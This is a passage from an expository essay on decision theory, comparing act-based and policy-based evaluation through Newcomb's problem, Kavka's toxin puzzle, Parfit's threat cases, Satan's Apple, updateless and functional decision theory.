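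Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, attacks the defence of two-boxing that says two-boxers never had the opportunity to get a million. He compares Newcomb's problem with Frankfurt cases. In a typical Frankfurt case, a man does something of his own accord, but somebody else would have made him do it if he had been about to choose differently. Many philosophers say that the man had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this description cannot use this defence in Newcomb's problem. His argument leaves the defence open to people who describe Frankfurt cases differently.

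Even without the word "opportunity", an act evaluator can ask which part of a person's winnings her decision caused. *Why one-box?*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, does this by distinguishing *winning agents* from *winning decisions*. One-boxers are the winning agents because the predictor gives money to people like them, but two-boxing is the winning decision because it gives the agent $1,000 more than she would otherwise have had. Someone who accepts this distinction can explain all the figures in the argument from wealth and still take both boxes.

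One reader objected that the distinction seems less attractive when more is at stake. Suppose the predictor saves a mother's daughter if he expects the mother to one-box. The reader thought that the mother should at least try to stop reasoning like a two-boxer if that reasoning would lead to her daughter's death. The dialogue's author answered that the daughter dies because of what the mother was like when the predictor examined her, which the mother can no longer control.

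## Can a good plan justify a step that looks bad when its time comes?

Some two-boxers say that one-boxers are winning agents but make losing decisions. They accept that a person can be better off with a disposition to choose badly. Several philosophers reject this view. They hold that if it is rational to make a plan, it can be rational to carry it out even when one would gain by dropping it. They developed their position mostly in work on promises, threats and intentions, where other people respond to what the agent intends to do.

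### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagined a billionaire who offers an agent a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but have no lasting effects. He will pay her $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention. She does not have to drink the toxin to get the money.

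She cannot get the money by planning tonight to change her mind after midnight, because then she does not intend to drink, and the scanner will detect this. The contract also forbids tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, or a hitman who will kill her if she fails to drink. She needs a reason to drink, and tomorrow afternoon she will have none, because by then she will have been paid or not, and drinking cannot change that.

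Suppose a day of illness is as bad for her as losing $10,000. The possible results are:

| | She intends at midnight to drink | She does not intend to drink |
|---|---|---|
| She drinks | $990,000 | −$10,000 |
| She does not drink | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Kavka's agent does better by $10,000 if she doesn't drink the toxin, whether or not she has been paid, just as two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever the opaque box holds. But she can check her bank account before she acts, so her position is closer to that of the hitchhiker who has reached town. CDT and EDT both recommend that she not drink.

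Evaluating her policy may give a different answer, depending on how closely her intentions match her later acts. Let *p* be the probability that she has the intention at midnight if her policy is to drink once the money arrives, and *q* the probability if her policy is to refuse. The first policy is worth *p* × $990,000 and the second *q* × $1,000,000, so drinking is the better policy if *p* is more than about 1.01 times *q*. If people could easily form the intention and then change their minds, *p* and *q* might be almost equal, and refusing would be better. But someone who knows that she will refuse can hardly intend to drink, so *q* is probably close to zero.

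Kavka concluded that we cannot always intend what we want to intend. Our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as our evidence limits what we can believe. To explain why the agent cannot form the intention, *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* distinguishes limits on what counts as an intention at all from limits on which intentions a person can form rationally. If only the second kind applies here, hypnosis could still give her the intention.

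The puzzle raises three separate claims:

- It would be good for the agent to have the intention.
- It is rational for her to form it.
- It is rational for her to carry it out.

The million dollars makes it hard to deny that forming the intention to drink the toxin is rational. Kavka thought she has every reason to form the intention but no reason to act on it, so we judge her by conflicting standards. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, agrees that forming the intention would be rational but denies that drinking would be. He adds that the intention, though rational, might be impossible to form.

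According to Levy, the most popular solution in the philosophical literature is that drinking is rational. Its defenders say that if it was rational to intend an act in certain circumstances, and those circumstances arise as the agent expected, then it is rational to perform the act, whatever she prefers by then. On this view, the act is rational because the intention was, which reverses the usual explanation.

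### From rational dispositions to rational acts

The philosopher David Gauthier first defended a view of this kind for dispositions. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that self-interested people have reason to be trustworthy, because others can often tell who is trustworthy and exclude those who are not from agreements that benefit everyone involved. He concluded that it is rational for them to act on this disposition and keep an agreement even when they would do better to break it.

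Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, rejects the last step. He agrees that making oneself trustworthy may be rational, but thinks acting on that disposition may still be irrational.

He describes two people on a desert island who can read each other's dispositions. One of them tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The other defends himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. This works until the first man, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If it is rational to act on any disposition one had good reason to acquire, the second man should refuse and die.

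Gauthier once accepted this conclusion. He later required that the agent still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Parfit then changed the story so that the man would have died long ago if he had not learned to ignore threats, so acquiring the disposition did make his life go better. But a rescue party has just landed on the beach, and he only has to hand over a coconut to live and go free.

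Gauthier could instead say that it is rational to act on a disposition only if having it benefits the agent at the time she acts. That would allow the man to hand over the coconut, but it would undermine Gauthier's argument about promises. Trustworthiness benefits a person while she is negotiating an agreement. But if she has already received what she wanted and can break her promise secretly, she would do better to lose the disposition long enough to break it.

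Parfit's other main example comes from Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. While insane, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier answered that such behaviour is useful because it convinces the robber that the man is insane. Parfit therefore supposes that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does, so burning the manuscripts does no good. Taking the drug was rational, but it is hard to believe that burning the manuscripts was.

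This example counts against judging acts by the dispositions that produce them, but not against policy evaluation. The robber responds to the drug, so taking it and sparing the manuscripts would be a better policy than taking it and burning them. The man may be unable to follow the better policy, but we don't have to call it rational when he burns the manuscripts instead.

The coconut case is harder for policy evaluation. Suppose the other islander makes threats constantly if he expects the man to give in, and only by accident if he expects him to refuse. If accidents are rare enough, refusing every threat is the best policy to adopt in advance. A man who follows it must refuse in the coconut case too, and die, unless he can make an exception for accidental threats without inviting deliberate ones.

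### Judging a course of action as a whole

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) asks which courses of action an agent can choose as wholes, rather than starting from dispositions as he did before. He illustrates this with a story adapted from David Hume.

Two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart. Each would do better if they harvested both fields together. The farmer whose crops ripen first wants help now and can offer help in return. But he does not care about his neighbour, and he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, where nobody will be able to punish him for breaking his word. The neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and will help him only if she believes he will help her.

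Suppose that receiving help is worth $1,000 and giving it costs $400. The first farmer gains $600 if he gets help and returns it, $1,000 if he gets help and leaves for Florida, and nothing if he harvests alone. A farmer who considers only the future effects of each act knows that he will not return the help. He therefore cannot sincerely promise to return it, and he harvests alone.

Gauthier argues that this farmer has misunderstood his reasons. Giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it would bring him the most money, and it could happen, but he cannot *choose* it as a whole, because to give a sincere assurance he must intend to keep it. The best course he can choose is to give the assurance and keep it, and this is his reason for helping when the time comes.

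An opponent might accept that this is a reason but say that saving $400 is a better one. Gauthier replies that the farmer would foresee having this better reason and be unable to give the assurance. The same problem arises if the plan provides the stronger reason today and the $400 provides the stronger reason next week, because the farmer cannot sincerely promise to do one thing if he knows he will have most reason to do another.

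Gauthier also rejects the objection that harvesting alone is the best a rational person can do. He argues that being rational does not limit a person's options the way weak muscles might, since a rational person can perform any act that she would perform if she had sufficient reason to. If someone who acts successfully on her reasons must expect to fall short of her own aim, he thinks we should reconsider what her reasons are. But he concedes that no account can remove every such conflict, because people deliberate at different times.

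As Levy applies the view to the toxin puzzle, once the agent has the money, she should abandon her plan to drink only if carrying it out would leave her worse off than if she had never made it. Drinking leaves her with $990,000, and without the plan she would have had nothing, so she should drink.

The same comparison treats threats differently from promises. Suppose the farmer threatens to burn down both farms unless his neighbour helps, and she refuses. Burning them down would leave him worse off than if he had never made the threat, so he should not do it. The comparison also lets Parfit's islander hand over the coconut in the first version of the story. In the second version, he would have died long ago without his plan to ignore threats, so he has done better with the plan even if he refuses now and dies. The comparison therefore gives him no reason to abandon it.

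Levy thinks Gauthier makes the wrong comparison. Planning to drink and then drinking is better than never planning to drink, but that does not show that drinking is better than not drinking. Levy argues that if we judge a whole course of action by comparing its results with those of its alternatives, we should presumably judge each act the same way, which means comparing drinking with not drinking. To avoid this, Gauthier would have to show that if a course of action is rational, so is every step in it. The only argument Levy finds for this is that people do better if they stick to good plans, which could be true even if some of the steps are irrational.

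Gauthier could reply that the agent cannot get the million if she agrees with Levy. That may be true, but it would show only that believing Levy's view is bad for her. Parfit reports an objection by Shelly Kagan to an early version of Gauthier's argument, which started from the standard theory that an act is rational if it is best for the agent. Gauthier argued that, under this theory, it is rational for people to replace it with his own, because they would benefit. Kagan objected that the two theories conflict, so if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the standard theory is false, its implications about what to believe do not matter. Gauthier later dropped this starting point, but Parfit thinks a belief's usefulness is still no evidence that it is true.

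### Resolute choice and rule worship

Edward McClennen defended a similar position in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He argued that it can be rational to be a resolute chooser, who makes the best plan and then carries it out. He rejected *separability*, the principle that an agent partway through a plan should choose as she would if her decision problem began at that moment. On his view, how she reached that moment can matter, because she is completing a plan she had good reason to make.

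A resolute chooser could abandon her plan later but sticks to it, so she saves whatever a sophisticated chooser would pay to bind herself. She does not need resolve when the two standards agree, as they do for the doctor with the test results.

In the toxin puzzle, the agent needs a great deal of resolve to drink. Critics compare people who carry out such plans to the "rule worshippers" whom J. J. C. Smart accused of following a useful rule even when breaking it would clearly do more good. The agent made her plan only to get the million dollars. Once she has the money, drinking respects the plan but can no longer promote its purpose.

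Michael Bratman does not go this far, but he tries to explain why people should often keep their intentions. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he starts from the fact that people have limited time and need to coordinate with each other and with their own later acts. They could not coordinate if they reopened every decision whenever they had the chance. Someone who has booked a holiday should usually not reconsider it each time she sees an advertisement for another resort, even though she would occasionally find a better one.

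Bratman argues that the good effects of a habit of not reconsidering plans can justify not reconsidering in a particular case. This is a two-level view, on which we judge the habit by its effects and the particular case by the habit. But he limits it to cases where the person does not deliberate again. If she has reconsidered and can see that her plan now has nothing in its favour, the usefulness of the habit does not give her a reason to carry out the plan. He intends this restriction to avoid a charge like Smart's.

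A later paper, Bratman's *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999), deals with people who do reconsider. Alberts explains in *Bratman on Intending* that Bratman found both resolute and sophisticated choice inadequate. Resolute choice leaves people too little freedom to respond to a new ranking of their options, and sophisticated choice cannot explain why they should sometimes stick to a plan despite such a ranking. He proposes asking how the agent would feel once the plan is over. Roughly, she has reason to stick to it if she would then be glad she had done so and would regret having given up.

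The impatient agent planned to wait for $150 but prefers $100 when day 30 comes. On day 31 she will be glad if she waited and sorry if she did not, so Bratman's test supports waiting. The toxin agent will have her million whether or not she drinks. If she drinks, she will spend the next day ill and wish that she had not, so the test does not support drinking. It would not support paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker either, because once the hitchhiker is safely home, she would rather have kept her $1,000.

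Bratman's account supports keeping to a plan through temporary changes of preference. But someone who wants to take only one box after seeing $1 million in it will still prefer the extra $1,000 the next day, so the account gives them little help.

### Does an earlier plan have authority?

Brian Hedden denies that a past plan has any authority of its own. In *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), he argues that what it is rational for a person to believe or do at a time depends on her state at that time. For this purpose, her relation to her earlier and later selves is the same as her relation to other people. An earlier plan can still matter as evidence. If she remembers thinking carefully about a choice, she may learn from her conclusion something she has since forgotten, much as she might learn from a friend's advice. But the toxin agent remembers exactly why she planned to drink, and that reason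 no longer applies.

On Hedden's view, an agent whose plan fails resembles a group that fails to cooperate, whose members may each choose rationally even though they would all have done better under an agreement. McClennen also sees a person's successive choices as a coordination problem, but he thinks a rational agent can solve it by being resolute. A drawback of Hedden's view is that it implies a person who makes a plan and drops it for no new reason is not irrational merely for changing her mind. His opponents think that an agent is someone who acts over time, and that a standard for momentary states leaves out part of what makes her rational.

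The inference that divides the two sides can be stated in three lines:

1. It is best for the agent to have a certain disposition or plan.
2. The disposition or plan leads to a certain act.
3. So the act is rational.

Line 3 does not follow without a further premise that an act is rational if it is part of a rational plan. Supporters need a reason to believe this principle other than the benefits of believing it. They also have to say when the plan must be best and what they are comparing it with. Parfit's examples show that a principle that justifies keeping promises can easily justify pointless deaths as well.

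Opponents can block the general inference from a good disposition to a rational act with a single convincing case in which such a disposition leads to an irrational act. That case would not refute a narrower principle, like one that applies only to plans an agent can choose as wholes. To reject a narrower principle, opponents have to defend judging each act by its own effects, even though people who do so can foresee losing money, a bad result by their own standard. Gauthier thinks this loss shows a fault in the standard, while Hedden and Parfit attribute it to the situations people face.

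The same disagreement underlies an argument about envy in Newcomb's problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory, suggested that a rational person should never envy someone else's mere choice. Yet Rachel, a two-boxer, envies Irene, a one-boxer, whose choice she could have made herself. Chappell replies in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* that Rachel envies Irene's disposition, not her choice. Ideally, Rachel would have had that disposition when the predictor examined her, and then taken both boxes anyway. Gauthier would say that Rachel cannot choose this combination as a plan. Chappell can agree, because Rachel is no longer choosing a plan when she stands in front of the boxes.

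### Satan's Apple

In the toxin puzzle, an opponent of Gauthier can at least say that someone else rewards the agent for her state of mind. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2004) describes a case in which nobody predicts or scans the agent, but steps that are each good still lead together to disaster.

In Satan's Apple, Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple, one at a time. If she takes infinitely many, she loses her place in Eden, and that loss is worth −10 to her. In Meacham's version, the first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. Satan makes each offer in half the time of the previous one, so he finishes within two minutes.

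Consider her decision about the first piece. Let *x* be the total value of the other pieces that she will take.

| Other pieces she takes | Refuse the first piece | Take the first piece |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many | *x* | *x* + 1/2 |
| Infinitely many | *x* − 10 | *x* − 9½ |

Taking the piece is better by 1/2 in either row, because one piece cannot change whether Eve takes finitely or infinitely many. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, with that piece's value in place of 1/2. If Eve follows it each time, she ends up with −9, although she could have had 0 by refusing every piece.

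Arntzenius and colleagues say that Eve should not take all the pieces if she has to decide about them all at once. They compare this to choosing clothes. If a man has finitely many outfits and his green trousers improve every one of them, the best outfit must include the trousers, because any outfit without them would be better with them. But this argument assumes that there is a best outfit. Eve has no best selection of pieces, so even though each piece improves every selection, it doesn't follow that she should take them all.

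Policy evaluation runs into the same difficulty. If Eve stops after the first *n* pieces, she gets

1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ = 1 − 1/2ⁿ.

Stopping after 10 pieces gives Eve about 0.999, and stopping after 11 gives her slightly more. Every stopping point is worse than the next one, and never stopping is worse than all of them, so Eve has no best policy to follow.

She could settle for a policy that is good enough. Suppose she accepts any policy whose value is within 0.001 of 1, which includes stopping after 10 pieces or at any later point. This still does not guarantee that she will stop. When Satan offers her the eleventh piece, taking it fits the policy of stopping after 11, and taking the twelfth fits the policy of stopping after 12. The same holds for every later piece, so each choice can fit some acceptable policy even if she ends up taking every piece, which no acceptable policy allows.

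Suppose Eve has planned to stop after 10 pieces, though she could just as well have chosen 11. Meacham notes that Gauthier's and McClennen's theories then *require* her to stop at 10, whereas rules that only rank policies may merely permit it.

Arntzenius and his co-authors reject this solution. Once Eve has taken the pieces she planned to take, the next piece will still be worth more to her than nothing, and a plan she can revise gives her no reason to refuse it. What she should do depends on how she expects her present choice to affect her later ones. If she is sure that taking the first piece would cause her to take all the others, and that refusing it would cause her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. But they conclude that if she is always sure her present choice has no influence on later ones, she is rationally required to take every piece.

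To make this easier to accept, they give Eve's decisions to infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, one for each piece. Each adviser wants only what is best for her. Adviser 37 knows that he cannot affect what the others do, so he should tell her to take piece 37. The rest reason in the same way, and Eve is expelled. An evidential theorist could disagree if the advisers think alike, because one adviser's refusing a piece would then be evidence that the others will refuse theirs. The three authors are causal theorists, so they do not count this as a reason to refuse.

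According to Arntzenius and colleagues, Eve's problem is that she cannot bind herself, not that she is irrational. If she could irrevocably commit to taking only the first million pieces, she would get almost the whole apple and stay in Eden. They reject a separate rule for judging sequences of choices, because people face decisions one at a time. If each of Eve's choices is rational, they see nothing left to criticise.

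The commitment would have to be extremely reliable. James Dreier pointed out that even a tiny chance of weakness would defeat it. Suppose that, after binding herself, Eve still has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece. She is offered infinitely many pieces, so with probability 1 she will take infinitely many and lose her place in Eden. The same calculation applies to a resolute Eve who occasionally slips.

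### Is the inability to bind oneself an excuse?

Meacham turns this defence into a general rule, which he calls the *Binding Principle*. Under this rule, a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

He says binding might mean either an extra option that takes the agent directly to the result of following a certain plan, or extra willpower that enables her to carry out whatever plan she makes. Arntzenius and his co-authors must mean the extra option. Willpower alone would not help an agent who follows standard decision theory at every step, because she would have to stop following the theory to carry out a plan that violates it.

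The principle also protects EDT, but not CDT, from the argument from wealth. An evidential theorist does badly with the transparent boxes and in the baseball series only if she cannot bind herself in advance, so under the principle those results do not count against EDT. But binding herself does not help a causal theorist if Newcomb's predictor acted before she was born.

Meacham rejects the principle because an agent who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different decision problem. If a theory leads Eve to disaster when she cannot bind herself, it is no defence that she would have been fine in some other situation.

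He compares this to an earlier debate about *Death in Damascus*, a case from Gibbard and Harper. A man must go to either Damascus or Aleppo. Death has predicted where he will go and is waiting there. If the man becomes confident that he will go to Aleppo, he should expect Death to be there, so CDT recommends Damascus. If he becomes confident that he will go to Damascus, CDT recommends Aleppo. Whichever city he chooses, he will think that he should have chosen the other.

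Some causal theorists replied that the man could toss a coin. If Death cannot predict the coin, the man has a 50% chance of surviving and can be content with his decision to toss it. Meacham answers that this changes the problem. In the original case, the man has no such coin, and we want to know what he should do without one. Omniscience would help him too, but nobody thinks that a theory can ignore its bad results for people who lack it.

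The Binding Principle may seem plausible because it resembles a better principle, that we should not blame a particular theory for a bad result if no theory could avoid that result without binding. But some theories can keep Eve in Eden without binding her. Meacham mentions those of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen, and a "cohesive" theory of his own, on which an agent should do what she would have bound herself to do at the start.

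Arntzenius and his co-authors could reply that these theories keep Eve in Eden by telling her to refuse pieces that she would be better off taking. Whether that is a fault depends on whether a good plan can make such a refusal rational, so the objection to the Binding Principle does not settle the dispute about plans. But given that objection, defenders of standard decision theory cannot dismiss Eve's expulsion as irrelevant. Meacham himself counts such results against a theory and weighs them with everything else, but does not treat them as refutations.

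His last example, which does not depend on infinitely many choices, comes from Reed Richter. In 1986 Richter put the man from *Death in Damascus* halfway between the two cities, each an hour away. Night will fall in five hours. If the man is still in the desert then, jackals will eat him, which is worse than meeting Death in a city. He is also tired and thirsty, and wants to arrive soon.

The man decides each step separately. As he walks towards Aleppo, he becomes more confident that he will end up there, and therefore that Death is waiting there. CDT then recommends turning back. As he approaches Damascus, the reverse happens. He might foresee all this, in which case a few steps should not change his mind about where he will end up. To avoid this complication, Meacham supposes that after every step the man has some chance of stumbling further in a random direction, so that each step towards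 Aleppo does make him more likely to finish there.

The man wanders back and forth for four hours, until he has just enough time to reach the nearer city. Death is almost certainly waiting for him there, as he would have been if the man had walked straight to either city at the start. If the man could bind himself, he would choose a city and go, and the Binding Principle would excuse CDT for the wasted hours. But he has only finitely many steps to take, and walking straight to either city is clearly a better policy than wandering, so his trouble, unlike Eve's, does not come from the lack of a best plan.

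## How does a decision theory that ranks policies work?

Gauthier and McClennen tell an agent to carry out a good plan that she has made. Other theories also compare policies but do not require her to have made a plan. An agent who follows such a theory can meet a problem for the first time, work out which policy would have been best, and do what that policy prescribes for her situation.

### The common procedure

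These theories share a procedure with four steps:

1. List the policies open to the agent.
2. Score each policy by the prior. The score is what she could expect if that policy were in force, given the probabilities from before her observations.
3. Select the policy with the highest score.
4. Find the act that this policy assigns to what she has actually observed, and perform it.

In one version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, a predictor who is 99% accurate fills the second box if and only if he predicts that the agent would take only that box if she saw it full.

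| Policy | Chance that the box is full | Payoff if full | Payoff if empty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box whatever she sees | 0.99 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Take both whatever she sees | 0.01 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Take one if it is full, both if it is empty | 0.99 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both if it is full, one if it is empty | 0.01 | $1,001,000 | $0 | $10,010 |

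The agent selects the third policy. If she then sees a million dollars, she takes only that box and leaves $1,000 behind. If she sees an empty box, she takes both.

The policy evaluator's observation matters only at step 4. An act evaluator who sees the million sets the probability that the box is full to 1, then compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000. The policy evaluator also knows that the box is full, but she doesn't change the second column of the table. The doctor with the test results could use either method, because her policy has no effect on the probabilities.

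To carry out step 2, the agent needs a prior and a way to work out what would happen if a given policy were in force. The choice of prior raises problems, but the theories below differ mainly in how they work out what would happen under a policy.

### Cohesive expected utility

Meacham's cohesive theory, which can keep Eve in Eden without binding her, ranks *comprehensive strategies*. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem, and a decision problem consists of the agent's current probabilities, her current utilities and the acts open to her. The cohesive expected utility of a strategy CS is

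CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ *ic*(*w*ᵢ : CS) × *iu*(*w*ᵢ).

Here *w*ᵢ is a possible world, *ic* gives the agent's initial probabilities, and *iu* gives her initial utilities. She should perform the act picked out by a strategy that maximises this sum.

The colon in *ic*(*w* : CS) is a placeholder. In the evidential version, the expression is the initial probability of *w* given that she follows the strategy. In the causal version, it is the probability of *w* *imaged* on the strategy. Imaging shifts the probability of worlds where she does not follow the strategy to worlds where she does, without changing whatever the strategy cannot affect.

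Both versions recommend one-boxing if the predictor examines the agent during her life. If he made his prediction before she was born, the causal version recommends two-boxing and the evidential version still recommends one-boxing. They can also disagree about the smoking lesion. If a strategy of smoking is evidence that the agent has the lesion, the evidential version may recommend not smoking, whereas the causal version recommends smoking.

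Meacham stresses that his theory, unlike McClennen's, does not require willpower, foresight or any earlier commitment. It only specifies which act an agent should perform, as CDT and EDT do. People may find it hard to leave $1,000 on a table, but they sometimes find standard decision theory hard to follow too.

The theory also accounts for what the agent has learned. She chooses a strategy using her initial probabilities, but what she does under that strategy depends on her current ones. Under the doctor's best strategy, she treats a patient if she now thinks the probability of illness is 1 in 3, but not if she thinks it is 1 in 73.

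One drawback of the formula is that it depends on the agent's past, which she may have forgotten, and on desires that she may no longer have. Meacham therefore offers a second formula, which depends only on her present state of mind and the acts available:

CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ *cr*(*ic*ᵢ) × Σⱼ *ic*ᵢ(*w*ⱼ : CS) × *u*(*w*ⱼ).

Here *cr*(*ic*ᵢ) is her current probability that *ic*ᵢ was her initial set of probabilities, and *u* is her current utility. Suppose she cannot remember whether she initially thought Newcomb's predictor was 99% or 50% accurate, and considers these equally likely. In the evidential version, one-boxing is worth 0.5 × $990,000 + 0.5 × $500,000 = $745,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.5 × $11,000 + 0.5 × $501,000 = $256,000.

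The two formulas can give different results when an agent's aims change, as with the impatient agent who planned to wait for $150 but on day 30 prefers to take $100. If her initial preferences are the ones she had on day 0, she should wait according to the first formula and take the $100 according to the second. So a theory can rank policies from an earlier standpoint without requiring an agent to follow her earlier desires over her present ones.

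Several people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial probabilities rather than her current ones. He answers that the challenge begs the question if "reasonable" means "recommended by standard decision theory". If it means "recommended by the cohesive theory", then her act is reasonable by her current probabilities too. He thinks we are justified in accepting the cohesive theory to the extent that it gives the right advice in particular cases. His defense therefore depends on intuitions about cases, and a two-boxer who thinks it is plainly wrong to leave $1,000 beside a visible million will count that case against the theory.

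### From single acts to whole mappings

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed *updateless decision theory* (UDT) in a 2009 post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. It is called updateless because the agent does not update her prior on her observations before she scores her options. According to a LessWrong article, an agent who follows UDT should behave as if she had already made every commitment she would have wanted to make, without having to think of them all in advance.

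Dai soon revised the theory. Let *o* be the agent's observation, *f* her policy, and E(*u* | …) the expected utility under the prior, given whatever follows the bar. The two versions can be set beside EDT:

- EDT: perform the act *a* with the highest E(*u* | *o*, *a*).
- UDT 1.0: perform the act *a* with the highest E(*u* | *f*(*o*) = *a*).
- UDT 1.1: find the policy *f* with the highest E(*u* | *f*), and perform *f*(*o*).

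Under UDT 1.0, the agent no longer takes *o* as given. She asks how things would go, on average, if her policy assigned *a* to *o*. But she still chooses the action for each observation separately, and Dai found that this can prevent her from coordinating with herself.

In his example, someone copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns her own number and chooses A or B without communicating with the other. They receive money only if they choose differently. Let the prize be $10 each.

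Under UDT 1.0, copy 1 asks what she could expect if her policy assigned A to the number 1. The answer depends on what the policy assigns to the number 2. If she thinks the other copy will make the same choice as her, A and B are both worth nothing. If she thinks the other copy is equally likely to choose either letter, whatever she does, A and B are both worth $5. Either way, she has no reason to prefer one letter. Copy 2 is in the same position, and since they think alike, they may well break the tie in the same way and get nothing.

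Under UDT 1.1, each copy ranks the whole mapping from numbers to letters:

| Choice of copy 1 | Choice of copy 2 | Payment to each |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two mappings tie for first place, so the copies still need a tie-breaking rule, such as taking the first in alphabetical order. But they now apply the rule to the same list of mappings, and both select the one in the second row. Copy 1 then chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, without needing an agreement.

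The LessWrong article gives an example in which the agent should make the same choice however a coin lands. Someone tosses the coin, shows her the result, and lets her choose $10 or $20. He also simulates what she would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. Suppose the coin lands heads, and under her prior there is a 90% chance that she would choose $10 after tails, whatever she chooses after heads. Under UDT 1.0, asking for $10 is worth 0.9 × $10 = $9 and asking for $20 is worth 0.1 × $20 = $2, so she asks for $10. If she has the same opinion about heads when the coin lands tails, she asks for $10 then too, as she expected. Under UDT 1.1, the policy of always asking for $20 scores $20, more than any other policy.

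UDT also has unusual implications for threats. Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Suppose a theft would cost her $100 and carrying out the threat a further $300. Bob steals from everyone who would let it go, but from only 5% of people who would retaliate. A policy of letting it go costs Alice $100, and a policy of retaliating costs her an average of 0.05 × $400 = $20. Under UDT, she should therefore retaliate even after Bob has stolen from her, even though retaliating then can only lose her another $300. This violates the standard game-theoretic requirement that each player's strategy be the best one from every point in the game onwards, including points the players don't expect to reach. Gauthier would also reject retaliating, since by then Alice would be better off if she had never made the threat.

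### Two kinds of blackmail

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) use *policy selection* to mean choosing the best mapping from observations to acts and then applying it to the actual observation. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of advanced AI, and their interest in predictors is practical, since someone who obtains a program's source code may be able to work out what the program will do.

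They illustrate it with a wealthy artificial agent that trades stocks. A researcher who can predict its behaviour has written a computer virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. If he releases the virus, the agent can stop it by paying him $100 million within a day. He will release it only if he is quite sure the agent will pay.

Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. Policy selection recommends refusing, in which case he has no reason to release it. Suppose the chance of an attack is *d* if the agent's policy is to pay and *e* if its policy is to refuse, and the virus costs exactly $150 million. A policy of paying then costs $100*d* million on average and a policy of refusing costs $150*e* million, so refusing is better whenever *e* is less than two thirds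 of *d*, even if the researcher is an imperfect predictor.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that selecting a policy always does at least as well as choosing acts in the light of observations. One available policy is to do whatever an act evaluator would do after each observation, so an agent that selects policies can always copy the act evaluator if that is best. This is correct if performance means the score under the prior, but it is not true of every outcome. For example, an agent that refuses to pay and meets a researcher who has misjudged it loses $50 million more than one that gives in.

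In another of their cases, it is EDT that gives in to the blackmailer. There is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost the agent $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal will happen and predicts whether the agent would pay him $100 million if asked. He sends a letter asking for the money if either

- there is no scandal and he predicts that the agent will pay, or
- there is a scandal and he predicts that it will refuse.

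The letter explains all this. Once the agent has received it, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so under EDT the expected loss is $100 million from paying and $150 million from refusing. EDT therefore recommends paying, although the payment cannot prevent a scandal.

Ranking policies gives the opposite answer, even if the agent treats its policy as evidence. Before the letter arrives, a policy of paying tells it nothing about the company, so the chance of a scandal is 0.4% either way. In millions of dollars, the average losses are:

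- Policy of paying: 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2
- Policy of refusing: 0.004 × 150 = 0.6

An agent with a policy of refusing receives the letter only when there is bad news, but the policy doesn't make bad news more common. CDT also recommends refusing here, so policy evaluation agrees with CDT and not with EDT, as it does in the baseball bets.

### Supposing that one's procedure gives a different answer

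In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe a decision procedure as a mathematical function that takes an agent's beliefs and goals as inputs and outputs an act. According to functional decision theory (FDT), the agent should ask which output of this function would bring about the best outcome.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems *subjunctively depend* on a function if they both compute it. Their example is two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both are working, each will show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, though neither influences the other. Their answers match because they compute the same sum.

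Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin who reasons exactly as she does. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. CDT recommends defecting, because her choice cannot affect her twin's, so both end up with $1,000. Under FDT, she considers what would happen if the function they share output "defect" and what would happen if it output "cooperate". Her twin would make the same choice in each case, so she would get $1,000 by defecting and $1,000,000 by cooperating, and she cooperates.

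The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem if the predictor has an accurate model of how the agent decides. The model plays the role of a twin. When the agent imagines her decision function giving the output "take both boxes", she imagines the model giving that output too, in which case the opaque box is probably empty.

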